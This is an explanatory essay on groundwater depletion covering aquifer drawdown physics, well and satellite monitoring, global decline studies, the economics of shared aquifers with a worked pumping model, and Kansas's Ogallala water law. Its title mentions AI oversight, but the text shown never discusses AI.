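# Groundwater depletion and shared aquifers as slow crises without an owner, and the comparison with human oversight of AI

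## How an aquifer is drained and how anyone finds out

Groundwater is the water that fills the pores and cracks in soil and rock below the land surface. An aquifer is a body of rock or sediment that holds this water and yields it to wells. The top of the saturated ground is the water table, and a well has to reach below it to draw water. Rain, rivers and surplus irrigation water seep down into the aquifer, and in some places people add water on purpose. Hydrologists call all of this recharge.

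Cao, Gerges and colleagues (2026) report in *In-situ groundwater level monitoring reveals worldwide status, trends and impacts* that groundwater makes up 99 percent of the liquid fresh water on Earth and supplies 40 percent of the water used for irrigation. Withdrawals have roughly tripled since about 1960, from 312 cubic kilometres a year to more than 1,000, according to *Climate change is accelerating groundwater depletion*, a 2025 research summary from 10 New Insights in Climate Science.

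Overdraft means pumping more water from an aquifer than enters it over a period of years. Depletion is the lasting fall in stored groundwater that results. A fossil aquifer receives almost no new water, so even modest pumping depletes it by nearly the full amount withdrawn. The desert basins of northern Chile hold mostly fossil water. Mines and growing towns pump it, and water levels are falling by about 17 centimetres a year. Cao and colleagues report that several springs and wetlands have already dried up.

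### What one well does

A pump draws first on the water nearest to it. The level there drops, water flows in from further out, and the lowered surface forms a funnel, called the cone of depression, with the well at its lowest point. The US Geological Survey (USGS), the federal agency that studies the country's water, describes in *Understanding and Managing the Effects of Groundwater Pumping on Streamflow* (2013) how the cone deepens and widens for as long as the well draws on stored water.

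The hydrologist Charles Theis published the standard formula for the cone in 1935. It applies to an idealised aquifer with no edges and no recharge. The drop in level, s, at distance r from the well after time t is:

s = (Q / 4πT) × W(u), where u = r²S / 4Tt

Q is the pumping rate. T measures how easily water moves sideways through the aquifer. S is the storage coefficient, which in an ordinary aquifer is roughly the share of its volume that drains out as water when the level falls. W is a function that grows as u shrinks, so the drop is largest near the well and increases everywhere over time.

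USGS gives the example of a well that pumps 1,000 gallons a minute (about 5,450 cubic metres a day) from an aquifer 100 feet thick with a storage coefficient of 0.2. For this well, the formula gives a drop in water level after one year of about 3.9 metres at a distance of 30 metres, 1.7 metres at 300 metres, and 6 centimetres at 3 kilometres. After ten years, the drop is still only about 5 metres at 30 metres, but it has grown to about 70 centimetres at 3 kilometres. A farmer 3 kilometres away would notice nothing in the first year. By the tenth, a well she may never have thought about would have lowered her water level by most of a metre, and a similar well of her own would have lowered the level at the first well by the same amount. Where there are hundreds of wells, these drops add up.

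Some aquifers lie under a layer of clay or rock that keeps their water under pressure. Pumping from one of these confined aquifers lowers the pressure over a very wide area. In the USGS example, the cone of lowered pressure in the confined aquifer has about 2,000 times the volume of the cone in the ordinary aquifer, and its effect is still measurable about 95 miles away.

The cone stops growing when it has captured enough inflow to match the pumping, according to The Groundwater Project's textbook *Groundwater and Wells*. The captured water usually comes from a stream. A well a few metres from the bank can reduce the stream's flow within days, but a well tens of miles away may take decades or centuries. The stream keeps losing water after the pump is shut off, because water that would have reached it refills the cone instead. USGS notes that the worst loss of streamflow often comes after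 pumping has stopped. Full recovery can take longer than the pumping lasted.

### A water budget

The accounts of an aquifer fit on one line:

change in storage = recharge − natural outflow − pumping

Before anyone drills a well, an aquifer's recharge roughly equals its natural outflow to springs and rivers. Every litre a well takes must then come from storage or from that outflow. USGS therefore lists the popular rule that pumping is safe as long as it does not exceed recharge as a misconception. An aquifer pumped at exactly its rate of recharge can hold its level, but only because the wells take water that used to feed the rivers.

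The aquifer in the worked case is 30 metres thick and has a storage coefficient of 0.2, so its drainable water would form a layer 6 metres deep. This example assumes that recharge adds 25 millimetres a year, that pumping removes 125 millimetres a year averaged over the whole area, and that the water table has already dropped too low to feed any stream. The recharge and pumping figures are invented for illustration.

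| Case | Recharge (mm a year) | Pumping (mm a year) | Loss of water (mm a year) | Fall in water table (m a year) | Years until empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 25 | 125 | 100 | 0.5 | 60 |
| Pumping cut by a fifth | 25 | 100 | 75 | 0.38 | 80 |
| Pumping cut by four fifths | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 | no end |
| Fossil aquifer | 0 | 125 | 125 | 0.63 | 48 |

For every metre of water lost, the water table falls five metres, because only a fifth of the aquifer's volume is drainable water. Cutting pumping by a fifth, which would be a serious sacrifice for most farmers, makes the aquifer last twenty years longer but does not stop the decline. The last column also overstates how long irrigation can continue, because wells yield less as the saturated layer gets thinner, and irrigation becomes impractical some time before the aquifer is empty.

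Real budgets are much less certain than this one. Recharge is an estimate, and most of the world's irrigated land has no detailed measurements of how much farmers pump.

### Why the loss stays out of sight

For the person at the pump, a fall of half a metre a year hardly registers. The energy needed to lift water rises in proportion to the height of the lift, so if the water stands 50 metres down, the extra half metre adds about 1 percent to the energy used. A dry summer or a change in the electricity tariff would swamp that. Sooner or later the owner has to lower the pump, deepen the well or drill a new one, as USGS's *Groundwater Decline and Depletion* explains, and each of these looks like an ordinary repair bill. (Why owners who do understand the trend keep pumping anyway is a matter of economics.)

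Drilling and pumping can eventually become very expensive. In parts of Jordan, wells now commonly draw from about 300 metres down, and Cao and colleagues cite an estimate that drilling and pumping made up 15 percent of national energy costs in 2018. Some farms there have closed because deeper drilling would cost more than their crops could earn.

The public sees even less of the depletion than the well owner does. United Nations University's *The water crisis we can’t see is still growing* quotes the researcher Caitlyn Eberle on the Colorado River Basin, which in two decades has lost about as much groundwater as Lake Mead, a major reservoir on the river, can hold. Eberle says an empty Lake Mead would make headlines around the world.

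### Wells and satellites

The older way to detect depletion is to lower an instrument down an observation well and record the depth to water, year after year. This measures the level directly, and it is the only method that shows what is happening in a particular district. But each well covers a single point, and neighbouring wells can show opposite trends, sometimes because they tap layers at different depths. A well that runs dry drops out of the record just when its readings matter most. In a confined aquifer the level reflects pressure, so a steep fall may correspond to a small loss of water.

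Most countries do not share their groundwater measurements, according to Rodell and Reager's *Water Cycle Science Enabled by the GRACE and GRACE-FO Satellite Missions*, and even the USGS network has large gaps in the western United States.

The newer method is to measure changes in the water's mass from orbit. The Gravity Recovery and Climate Experiment (GRACE), a US and German mission, launched in 2002, and its successor, GRACE-FO, followed in 2018. Each consists of two satellites that orbit one behind the other, about 220 kilometres apart, and constantly measure the distance between them with microwaves. NASA explains that gravity is slightly stronger over areas with more mass and pulls on the leading satellite first, which changes the distance between the two. Scientists can use a month of these changes to map where mass has increased or decreased since the month before. On land, most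 of the change over months and years is water.

GRACE measures all the water together, including snow, lakes, soil moisture and groundwater. To isolate the groundwater, researchers subtract estimates of everything else. These estimates often come from computer models, and any error in them ends up in the groundwater figure. The method works at any depth, and researchers can use it without anyone's permission. It became well known for its use in northern India, where local reports had long described falling water levels but outside researchers could not get the well data.

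GRACE's main weakness is its coarse resolution. Its results are meaningful only when averaged over more than 150,000 square kilometres, a square nearly 390 kilometres on a side, according to NASA's *Monitoring Groundwater Changes for Water Resources Management* (2026), a set of answers to trainees' questions. Over an area that large, gains in a recovering aquifer can hide losses in a collapsing one. GRACE also measures only changes, so it cannot show how much water is left, and its data arrive three to four months late. It performs well within these limits. A review cited in *Reply to: Concerns regarding proposed groundwater Earth system boundary* compared GRACE results with local wells in large basins and found errors of 2 to 13 percent of the trend.

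Satellite records show that the problem is very large. In *Unprecedented continental drying, shrinking freshwater availability, and increasing land contributions to sea level rise*, Chandanpurkar, Famiglietti and colleagues (2025) analysed GRACE data from 2002 to 2024 and attributed 68 percent of the water lost from drying land outside the glaciated regions to groundwater. The satellites measured the total loss, but estimating groundwater's share of it required a hydrological model.

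### The global record

*Rapid groundwater decline and some cases of recovery in aquifers globally* (Jasechko, Seybold and colleagues, 2024) provides the best baseline from wells. The team gathered readings from about 170,000 observation wells in more than 40 countries that together account for about 75 percent of the world's groundwater withdrawals. They drew the boundaries of 1,693 aquifer systems by hand, using 1,236 local and regional studies. For each well with at least eight years of data since 2000, they calculated a trend using a method that a few bad readings barely affect. They then used the median trend among the wells in each aquifer system as the figure for that system.

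Groundwater levels fell by more than 0.1 metres a year in 36 percent of the systems and by more than 0.5 metres a year in 12 percent. They rose by more than 0.1 metres a year in only 6 percent. Rapid decline occurs mostly under dry farmland. It affects 17 percent of systems where crops cover more than a fifth of the land, and under 1 percent of systems where almost no land is cultivated.

The team could compare the years since 2000 with 1980 to 2000 for 542 of the systems. Declines accelerated in 30 percent, more than twice the share expected by chance. They slowed in 20 percent and reversed in 16 percent, and in another 13 percent levels rose in both periods. In the remaining fifth or so, levels that had been rising began to fall. More than 80 percent of the systems with accelerating declines also had less rain and snow in the later period. Drought cuts recharge and makes farmers pump more,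 so growing demand for water cannot explain all of the acceleration.

Most documented recoveries followed deliberate action. Bangkok licensed wells and charged for pumping. Near Tucson, Arizona, water managers refill an aquifer from the Colorado River. In Union County, Arkansas, where the aquifer was dropping by as much as two metres a year in 1997, a new local water board charged a pumping fee and voters approved a temporary tax to pipe in river water. Scientific American's *Groundwater Is Declining Globally, but There Are Hopeful Exceptions* reports that the water level in the worst-hit part of the aquifer is now 36 metres higher than in 2004. Several of these recoveries depended on a river with water to spare, though, and the Colorado has little, since it now rarely reaches the sea. Recovery is also slow. Among the 542 systems, falling levels drop on average four times as fast as rising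 ones climb.

Donald John MacAllister of the British Geological Survey points out in *Groundwater decline occurs globally but is not universal* that the well data cover almost none of Africa and omit much of Latin America and Southeast Asia. MacAllister also cautions that a falling water level does not by itself prove that pumping is unsustainable, because any new pumping lowers the level for a while before it settles at a new balance. That is fair, but it is little reassurance where levels have been falling for forty years and are now falling faster.

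The newer review, by Cao and colleagues at the International Groundwater Resources Assessment Centre, covers 42,844 wells in 47 countries, mostly from 2004 to 2023. It classifies 29 percent of wells as declining, 18 percent as rising and 53 percent as having no trend. A well counts as declining only if its fall is both statistically significant and large compared with its usual fluctuations.

This is lower than the 36 percent in the earlier study, probably mostly because the mix of places differs. Jasechko and colleagues count each aquifer system once, whereas Cao and colleagues count each well once, which gives more weight to countries with dense networks. Their case studies draw on 1,345 wells in Hungary and only 145 in the Indian state of Punjab. Hungarian levels fall by about 5 centimetres a year, which is steady enough for 72 percent of the wells there to count as declining, but is only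 half the rate that Jasechko and colleagues use as their threshold. Applying that threshold of 0.1 metres a year to the newer data lowers the share of falling wells to 16 percent, so the difference in tests makes the gap between the studies look smaller. Nothing in the newer review suggests that depletion has eased since 2024.

"No trend" is also a weaker finding than it sounds. A well's water level can show no trend if it fell for ten years and then recovered for ten, or if a nearby river leaks into the aquifer as fast as people pump.

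### What refilling does not bring back

Water levels can recover. Some of the damage that goes with a low level cannot.

Compaction is the clearest case of lasting damage. Water pressure in the pores of an aquifer helps to hold up the ground above. When the pressure drops, layers of clay compress and the surface sinks. Parts of Mexico City sink by tens of centimetres a year, cracking buildings and breaking water mains, and researchers expect no significant rebound even if the water returns. The compacted clay also stores less water than it did before. Raising water levels can still limit further damage. In Bangkok, where levels had fallen by up to 70 metres, the sinking slowed markedly after they began to rise, although the higher water has since made some old building foundations less stable.

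Salt contamination is nearly as hard to reverse. Near a coast, fresh groundwater flowing seaward keeps seawater out of the aquifer, and heavy pumping lets seawater move inland. Once salt has entered an aquifer, flushing it out with fresh water can take decades. Pumping can also make inland aquifers saltier. In northern Jordan, the dissolved salts in some wells rose from about 500 parts per million in the early 1970s to over 2,000, and in places over 4,000, by the 1990s and 2000s. The authorities had to close several town and irrigation wells.

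The water in a fossil aquifer belongs on the same list. Removing it does no damage in itself, but nothing will replace it within any period that matters to the people living above it.

### What "ownerless" means

A problem is ownerless when no single body has both the authority and the duty to deal with the whole of it. For an aquifer, the whole is the area across which one person's pumping lowers another person's water, and that area need not follow property lines or borders. A chart of a falling water table doesn't show whether anyone is in charge. That depends on the law and on what officials have done with it, and there are three quite different situations.

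Sometimes no public body has the power to limit pumping across the whole aquifer, and anyone with land and a drill may pump. Cao and colleagues describe access as unrestricted or unregulated in many regions.

Elsewhere authority exists but is split among several bodies. Pumping around Chicago and Milwaukee began in 1864 and by 1980 had lowered groundwater levels by as much as 900 feet. It created a single cone of depression under both Illinois and Wisconsin, and neither state can regulate wells in the other. Split authority does not always prevent recovery, because a body that controls only part of an aquifer may control the part that matters. Union County's board has no authority over the rest of the Sparta aquifer, which extends into other states, but it still raised the water level under the county's industries.

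In the remaining case, a body has the authority to act but doesn't use it. A ministry or water district may have every legal power it needs and still grant every new permit, or set a limit too high to ever restrict pumping. Jasechko and colleagues suspect something like this in many dry farming regions, where management has often been insufficient "either in concept or in implementation". Whether such a problem counts as ownerless depends on whether the law requires the body to act. If the law only allows it to act, half of ownership is missing, namely the duty. If the law requires action, the problem has an owner that is failing at its job. A new agency would not fix that, because it could just as easily leave its powers unused.

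## Why separate well owners pump too much, and what it costs them

A well owner who knows the water table is falling can still have good reason to keep pumping, because some of the water she leaves in the ground will flow towards her neighbours' wells, and they will pump it.

Economists call an aquifer a common-pool resource, like a fishery or a shared pasture, because it is hard to keep people from using it and whatever one user takes leaves less for the rest. An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the decision-maker, who therefore has no financial reason to consider it. When one farm's pump lowers the water in another farm's well, the extra cost to the second farm is an externality.

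In the best-known account of where this leads, *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968) imagined herders who share a pasture. A herder who adds an animal keeps all the money it brings in, while everyone shares the damage from overgrazing. Each herder therefore keeps adding animals, and together they ruin the pasture. Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon", meaning rules that users accept because the rules bind everybody.

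The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases that ended better. Her *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes communities, including water users around Los Angeles, that limited their own use of a shared resource without rules imposed from above. She shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for this work. An aquifer can be open to anyone or managed by a group that regulates access. Wikipedia's article *Tragedy of the commons* notes that open resources may collapse from overuse, but groups that regulate access have often kept theirs going.

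### How one farm's pumping harms the others

Pumping lowers the water level at other people's wells, so their owners pay more to lift each unit of water. It also leaves less water for later years, which matters when the aquifer can run out or wells begin to fail. A farmer who saves water cannot be sure of getting it later, so she has a reason to pump it before her neighbours do.

Negri (1989), in *The common property aquifer as a differential game*, separated the race from the cost of deeper pumping by comparing two versions of the same aquifer. In one, every farm commits at the start to a pumping schedule for all future years, and in the other, farms adjust their pumping to the amount of water left, as real farmers do. Under fixed schedules, a farm that saves water knows that its neighbours will not respond by pumping more. When they can respond, it has less reason to save. Negri found that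 the fixed version captures only the harm from deeper pumping, while the adjustable version also includes the race and leads to more overpumping. The waste from both effects grows with the number of landowners who can reach the aquifer.

Pumping does further harm where farmers irrigate from rivers in wet years and from wells in dry ones. These farmers rely on the aquifer as insurance, and each farm's pumping shrinks everyone's reserve. Provencher and Burt (1993), in *The Externalities Associated with the Common Property Exploitation of Groundwater*, call this a risk externality. It arises only if farmers dislike risk, and a calculation based on average income would miss it.

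### A pumping model with numbers

A simple model shows how much all this can cost. Suppose n identical farms share an aquifer and each pumps w units of water in a season. The water earns a farm aw − bw²/2. The first unit is worth about a, and each further unit is worth b less than the one before, because a farmer waters her most profitable crops first. Every unit that anyone pumps then costs every farm an amount k. So one farm's earnings are:

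earnings = aw − bw²/2 − k × (total pumped by all n farms)

Here k combines the cost of deeper pumping with the value of the water that will be missing later. A farm bears k whether or not it pumps. This is a simplification, because a farm pays no energy bill for an idle well.

A farmer deciding alone compares what one more unit brings her, a − bw, with what it costs her, k. She stops when the two are equal:

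pumping alone: w = (a − k) / b

The same unit also costs k to each of the other n − 1 farms, but she does not pay that. If the farms decided together, they would count the cost to all n of them:

pumping together: w = (a − nk) / b

With a = $100, b = $1, n = 100 and k = 50 cents, each farm pumps 99.5 units and earns about $25 when it decides alone. If the farms decided together, each would pump 50 units and earn $1,250. By deciding alone they lose 98 percent of what they could earn, though none of them is making a mistake. The last unit a farm pumps brings in 50 cents' worth of crops and costs that farm 50 cents, but it also costs the other 99 farms a total of $49.50.

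A farm that cut its pumping to 50 units while the rest carried on would lose $1,225, and each of the others would gain about $25. Each farm would also be tempted to break an agreement to pump 50 units. If the others kept to it, a farm that went back to 99.5 would earn about $2,475, nearly double its share under the agreement. In this model, 99.5 units is a farm's best choice whatever the others do. That is why Hardin wanted coercion, and why members of the groups that manage without a government still need some way to watch each other. A pumping fee would work too. At $49.50 a unit, each farm would choose to pump 50 units, and the farms could share the revenue.

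The size of the loss depends heavily on n and k:

| Farms (n) | Cost to each farm of any unit pumped (k) | Units per farm, alone | Units per farm, together | Earnings per farm, alone | Earnings per farm, together | Gain from agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.50 | 99.5 | 95 | $4,502 | $4,512 | 0.2% |
| 50 | $0.50 | 99.5 | 75 | $2,512 | $2,812 | 12% |
| 100 | $0.50 | 99.5 | 50 | $25 | $1,250 | about fiftyfold |
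| 100 | $0.05 | 99.95 | 95 | $4,500 | $4,512 | 0.3% |

An agreement on pumping is barely worth the trouble for ten farms, but a hundred farms would earn almost nothing without one. When each farm decides alone, their combined earnings fall from about $126,000 with 50 farms to $2,500 with 100, and a 101st farm would leave every farm with a loss. The game in *Harvesting the Commons* has a similar outcome. Herders first decide whether to use a pasture and then how many animals to bring. As joining gets cheaper, more herders join, and their total earnings from the pasture shrink towards zero.

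In the last row there are still a hundred farms, but k is a tenth as large. Each farm pumps 99.95 units where 95 would be best, and agreeing to pump 95 would raise its earnings by only 0.3 percent. The loss per farm is (n − 1)²k²/2b, which is proportional to the square of k, so cutting k to a tenth cuts the loss to a hundredth, from $1,225 to about $12. This happens because the first few units of overpumping bring in almost as much as they cost all the farms together, while each further unit does more net harm than the last.

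### The race in a laboratory

A model with a single season can't show the race to pump, because there is no later year to save water for. In *Governing a Groundwater Commons*, Gardner, Moore and Walker (1997) built a model with many periods and then had students at Indiana University play it as a game for money.

The students ordered tokens that stood for water. The first token cost one cent, and each token ordered raised the cost of later ones by a cent, just as pumping makes the remaining water deeper and more expensive to pump. Ten players played ten rounds. The group would earn the most, $219 in total, if each player ordered two tokens every round. If each player looked after only their own earnings and expected the others to do the same, they would order about 14 tokens apiece in the first round and almost none by the sixth, and would earn $130 in total.

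The students did worse than that. In the first round they ordered an average of 164 tokens, compared with 20 under the best plan and about 140 under the selfish one. Within two to four rounds, they had bought all the tokens worth buying. The three groups earned an average of 30 percent of the possible total.

Gardner and colleagues then tried two rules modelled on water law in the western United States. They halved the number of players and doubled the rounds to imitate a law that closes a basin to new wells, which raised the average to 44 percent. They limited each of ten players to 25 tokens over the whole game to imitate a fixed share of the aquifer, which brought the average to about 54 percent. The selfish plan needs only 22 tokens, so the cap still allowed it, and most of the cap's benefit probably came from stopping the greediest players. Each version had only three groups, one of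 them made up of students who had played before, so the exact percentages mean little. The experiment suggests that real people can be at least as wasteful as the theory predicts, even when they are all in one room and have had the rules explained.

A share limit ends the race to claim water, but pumping still costs more as the water level falls, so even a player guaranteed 25 tokens wants to buy them early, while they are cheap.

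### The case that management gains almost nothing

In 1980 the economists Micha Gisser and David Sánchez compared unregulated pumping with the best possible plan for a basin in New Mexico. Separate owners pumped faster than the plan called for, but the difference in what the water earned was negligible. Brill and Burness (1994), in *Planning versus competitive rates of groundwater pumping*, describe the result as a difference in principle that is negligible in quantity. Several later studies of other basins also found small gains from planning. If that is right in general, a public body with full authority over an aquifer could do little to increase what its water earns.

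The last row of the table shows how this can happen. The result depends on how nk, the cost to all the farms together of one more unit, compares with a, the value of the first unit of water. In the $1,250 case, nk is half of a. In the 0.3 percent case it is a twentieth, so even a perfect manager would ask each farm to give up only about five units in a hundred, all of them worth little.

Gisser and Sánchez's assumptions keep this cost low. They treat the basin as a bathtub, in which taking water out anywhere lowers the level everywhere by the same tiny amount. *On the spatial nature of the groundwater pumping externality* (Brozović, Sunding and Zilberman, 2006) calculates that amount for several aquifers that economists had studied with the bathtub model. In the unconfined ones, pumping an extra acre-foot (about 1,233 cubic metres) lowers the water by at most 0.003 millimetres. Gisser and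 Sánchez also assume that demand for water stays the same from year to year, with no growth in crop prices or in the irrigated area. Their aquifer is bottomless, and the only consequence of a falling water level is a linear rise in pumping costs. As costs rise, the separate owners pump less without being told to.

The water level still falls under these assumptions. A single sensible owner of the whole basin would drain the aquifer nearly as fast as separate owners would. A falling water level may therefore reflect a failure to cooperate, or it may be what the users would have chosen together.

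Management also costs money. In the 0.3 percent case, the roughly $12 that each farm would gain has to pay for meters, inspectors and lawyers. Koundouri (2004), in *Current issues in the economics of groundwater resource management*, reviewed the economic models and the tools that governments use to limit pumping. She complains that regulators usually design these tools without asking what information they would need to run them. But she also thinks the market has a limited ability to price something as complicated as groundwater properly, so she does not conclude that owners should be left to themselves.

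### Where the bathtub goes wrong

Brill and Burness point out that the New Mexico result came from one specific setting and conflicts with the common view that many aquifers will run down too early. The assumption of steady demand may explain the conflict. If demand grows, water saved now will be worth more later, but separate owners have little reason to save it.

The most developed objection is that a real well does most harm to its nearest neighbours. Brozović and colleagues put the Theis formula into an economic model. They calculated how much weight an ideal plan would give to one well's effect on another, and compared it with the weight in the bathtub version of the same aquifer.

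A bathtub model of an aquifer assumes that pumping lowers the water level equally everywhere. When researchers accounted for the distance between wells in two large unconfined aquifers, the Roswell Basin in New Mexico and the Texas High Plains, the estimated harm to a well half a mile (800 metres) away was 391 to 8,170 times the bathtub estimate. At ten miles it was 11 to 110 times as large, and at twenty miles it could be larger or smaller. In the small Crow Creek Valley aquifer in Montana, the two estimates roughly agreed, though the bathtub estimate was higher at half a mile. The researchers concluded that the bathtub model is good enough for small aquifers, or where wells are tens of miles apart, but misleading for large aquifers with wells every few miles.

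These ratios are too high because the two models count harm over different periods. For the spatial model, Brozović and colleagues added up the drop in water level over 164 years, discounting later years at 5 percent a year. For the bathtub model they counted only the year after the pumping, although the water level in that model stays down until something refills it. Counting the later years at the same discount rate would raise the bathtub figure about twentyfold. The ratio would then run from about 19 to 390 at half a mile, and from about a half to five at ten miles. Pumping also removes the same volume of water in both models, so more harm near the well must mean less harm somewhere else. The spatial model mainly changes who bears the harm, putting much of it on a few close neighbours and almost none on farms across the basin.

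That is still important for policy, because wells tend to cluster and a rule for a whole basin can miss a bad cluster. But Brozović and colleagues did not calculate the monetary gain from management, and left that for later work. Brozović, Sunding and Zilberman (2010) are also more guarded in the published version, where they write that the bathtub studies "generally incorrectly estimate" the harm. In the earlier draft, they had written that the studies generally understate it.

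Damage with a threshold is a bigger problem for the Gisser–Sánchez result. Pumping costs may rise smoothly, but seawater in a well, sunken land or a dry spring can come suddenly and last for decades. In the example of the hundred farms with k at 5 cents, agreement was worth only 0.3 percent. Suppose that pumping more than 9,600 units a season also lets in salt water and costs every farm $2,000. (The threshold and the damage are invented.) Deciding alone, the farms pump 9,995 units in total, so they cross the line and earn about $2,500 each. Together they would pump 9,500 units and earn $4,512 each, which is 80 percent more, even though the overpumping is the same 5 percent as before. No farm could prevent the damage by holding back alone, because the other 99 would still pump 9,895 units.

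*Is the Gisser and Sanchez model too simple* argues that pumping costs need not rise linearly as the water level falls, and that the original model gives no value to water that people benefit from without pumping it. Such water feeds rivers and, where the water table is high, helps hold up the land. A correct calculation of farm income may therefore leave out most of what a public body would be there to protect. Modellers who allowed for the aquifer running dry, limited how fast wells can yield water, or counted the natural outflow to rivers have since found larger gains from management.

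In *Do Environmental Markets Improve on Open Access?*, Ayres, Meng and Plantinga studied a major aquifer in southern California where a market for tradable pumping rights covers only part of the area. They compared land values on either side of the market's boundary and found substantial net benefits from the market, even though their method gives only a lower bound. Some of the benefit came from trade, which lets water move to whoever can earn most from it, so the estimate does not measure avoided overpumping alone. The finding is still evidence against the idea that managing an aquifer never pays.

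### Kansas wells and their neighbours

Most of this argument rests on models, but *Groundwater Pumping and Spatial Externalities in Agriculture* (Pfeiffer and Lin, 2009) tested whether farmers in western Kansas pump more when their neighbours do. Kansas requires holders of water rights to report how much they pump, and the study used records from about 8,000 wells a year from 1996 to 2005.

Neighbouring farms have similar soil and weather, so they would pump similar amounts even if they had no effect on one another. If they do affect one another, the influence runs both ways at once. A simple comparison therefore can't show how one farm's pumping affects another's. Pfeiffer and Lin needed something that changed a neighbour's pumping without otherwise affecting the farm in question, and they used the neighbour's permit. Every Kansas irrigator has a maximum annual amount, fixed when the owner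 first applied, and the state issued about three quarters of these permits between 1963 and 1981. A neighbour with a large permit pumps more today, for reasons that have little to do with this year's conditions on the farm next door. Pfeiffer and Lin predicted each neighbour's pumping from the permit, gave more weight to neighbours whose water was better connected to the farm's own, and checked whether the farm changed its pumping in response.

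This method may not remove all the similarity between neighboring farms, because those on good land may all have asked for large permits decades ago. Pfeiffer and Lin acknowledge this, and they partly address it by allowing for each farm's own permit, soil and rainfall.

Neighbours' pumping clearly lowers the water level at a farm's well, but it has much less effect on how much the farm pumps. A thousand acre-feet pumped within a mile lowered the level by about 1.5 feet (46 centimetres) by the following year, and the effect had nearly disappeared at three or four miles. The same thousand acre-feet led a farm to pump about ten acre-feet more. The farms that responded were mostly those with water flowing towards them from next door, and they apparently pumped more to maintain that flow.

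Few farms have much pumping nearby. The average well had about 239 acre-feet of other people's pumping within a mile, enough to add about 2.5 acre-feet to its own 136. That is an increase of about 2 percent, or a little over 20,000 acre-feet a year across the study area. The version published in a journal in 2012 gives the increase as 2.5 percent. It also reports that people who own several wells pump less at one when they pump more at another, as the theory predicts for an owner who bears the harm herself.

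Pfeiffer and Lin measured how farms respond to one another, so their 2.5 percent does not capture the whole loss from having no single owner, although they describe it as the share of pumping that is excessive because of these externalities. In the worked model above, each farm pumps 99.5 units whatever the others do. A test like theirs would therefore find no effect, even though the farms are losing 98 percent of their possible earnings. The Kansas result is good evidence that the race between close neighbours is weak there, but it is much weaker evidence about the harm that farmers ignore without racing anybody.

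Neighbours may matter more at an earlier stage, when a landowner decides whether to irrigate at all. Gabriel Sampson and Edward Perry of Kansas State University studied how farmers took up groundwater rights in the same part of Kansas. According to *Giving into Peer Pressure*, a summary from the Agricultural & Applied Economics Association, rights that people acquired under the influence of their peers account for about 11 million acre-feet of pumping. The response that Pfeiffer and Lin measured, 20,000 acre-feet a year, would take 550 years to add up to that much. Some of the influence may have been fear of missing out on the water, and some was probably just farmers seeing that irrigation worked well next door.

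## The Ogallala aquifer: eight states, and Kansas's attempts to cut pumping

The Kansas wells in Pfeiffer and Lin's study draw on the Ogallala aquifer, which lies under parts of eight states from South Dakota to Texas. It is the main part of the High Plains aquifer, and people in western Kansas use the two names almost interchangeably. Farmers began pumping it on a large scale around 1950. The USGS estimates that by 2019 the High Plains aquifer had lost about 286 million acre-feet (roughly 350 cubic kilometres), only about 9 percent of the water it held before large-scale pumping began.

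The loss is very uneven. Water levels have fallen by an average of more than 40 feet (12 metres) in Texas and more than 25 feet (8 metres) in Kansas, but hardly at all in Nebraska, where sandy soil lets in more rain and the saturated layer was thick to begin with. Conditions also vary widely within southwest Kansas. Sunflower State Radio's *Time for a reckoning* (2024) describes maps that an expert from the Kansas Geological Survey showed to farmers there. The aquifer was nearly gone in some places, while others had more than 60 years of water left even if nobody cut back.

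The Survey and the state's water regulators measure about 1,400 wells each January, when the irrigation pumps are off and levels have had some months to recover. In January 2025 they found drops of more than a foot in parts of Kansas, Allison Kite reported for the Kansas Reflector. Irrigation and a changing climate have also dried up about 150 miles of the Arkansas River between Garden City and Great Bend, according to *For decades, Kansas ignored the water crisis out west* (2026), a Kansas Press Association opinion column critical of local water managers.

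### One aquifer, several kinds of law

Texas follows the rule of capture, which its courts adopted in 1904. A landowner may pump the water under her land and owes nothing to a neighbour whose well goes dry, unless she pumped maliciously or wasted the water. Local groundwater districts can limit pumping, and one has covered much of the Texas Ogallala since the 1950s. But in 2012 the Texas Supreme Court held that landowners own the water beneath their land even before they pump it, so a district that restricts pumping too severely may have to compensate them.

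In Nebraska, 23 natural resources districts with elected boards manage groundwater. They can levy property taxes, require meters, stop new wells and cap what each irrigator pumps. The Upper Republican district, in the dry southwest of the state, has had caps since the late 1970s. Nebraska's water levels have fallen much less than those in Texas, though its soil and rainfall probably explain more of that than its law does. Some districts also faced pressure from Kansas, which is entitled to a share of the Republican River under an interstate compact. Kansas sued Nebraska in the US Supreme Court because Nebraska's wells were taking water that would have reached the river. In 2015 the Court ordered Nebraska to pay Kansas $5.5 million.

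Kansas was less strict with its own irrigators. On paper, its law is the strongest of the three. A 1945 statute dedicates all water in the state to the use of its people, and irrigators need permits. Older permits take priority over newer ones when water is short. But officials judged applications one at a time, and over the years they granted rights to far more water than recharge supplies. Irrigators can therefore drain the aquifer without exceeding their permits.

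Seniority could in principle correct this, because an owner with an old right can ask for newer wells nearby to be shut off. The Garetson family of Haskell County did so and in 2017 won a court order against two of a neighbour's wells. Few others have tried this. It requires suing a neighbour and protects one well at a time.

No body manages the aquifer across all eight states. In 2021, in a dispute between Mississippi and Tennessee over a different aquifer, the US Supreme Court ruled that it can divide groundwater between states as it divides rivers, but it acts only when a state sues. The lack of a shared manager matters less here than it might seem, because water moves through the Ogallala so slowly that a well has little effect beyond a few miles. Away from the state's borders, western Kansas is draining its own water, and Kansas could have stopped the depletion there without anyone else's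 consent.

### Two halves of one power

By the late 1960s, Kansas legislators were worried about depletion. A 1968 law allowed local people to form groundwater management districts, but nobody did. A second law, in 1972, led to the five districts that exist now. Three of them cover the Ogallala in western Kansas: District 4 in the northwest, District 1 in the west and District 3 in the southwest. Local landowners and water users elect the districts' boards, so most of the people who run a district also pump groundwater.

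A district can plan, recommend rules and set local standards, but it cannot order cuts by itself. The Kansas Attorney General told District 4 this in the early 1990s, when the district wanted to enforce its own conservation plan. Ordering cuts requires the chief engineer, the state official who heads the Division of Water Resources and issues the permits.

In 1978 the legislature gave the chief engineer power to restrict pumping in intensive groundwater use control areas (IGUCAs), according to the Kansas Department of Agriculture's *Intensive Groundwater Use Control Areas*. Inside an IGUCA, the chief engineer can close the aquifer to new permits, cap total pumping and reduce existing rights. Under the Kansas Legislature's *Designation of intensive groundwater use control area; orders; review* (2021), the chief engineer "shall designate" an area where certain conditions exist, such as excessive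 decline, and the public interest calls for controls.

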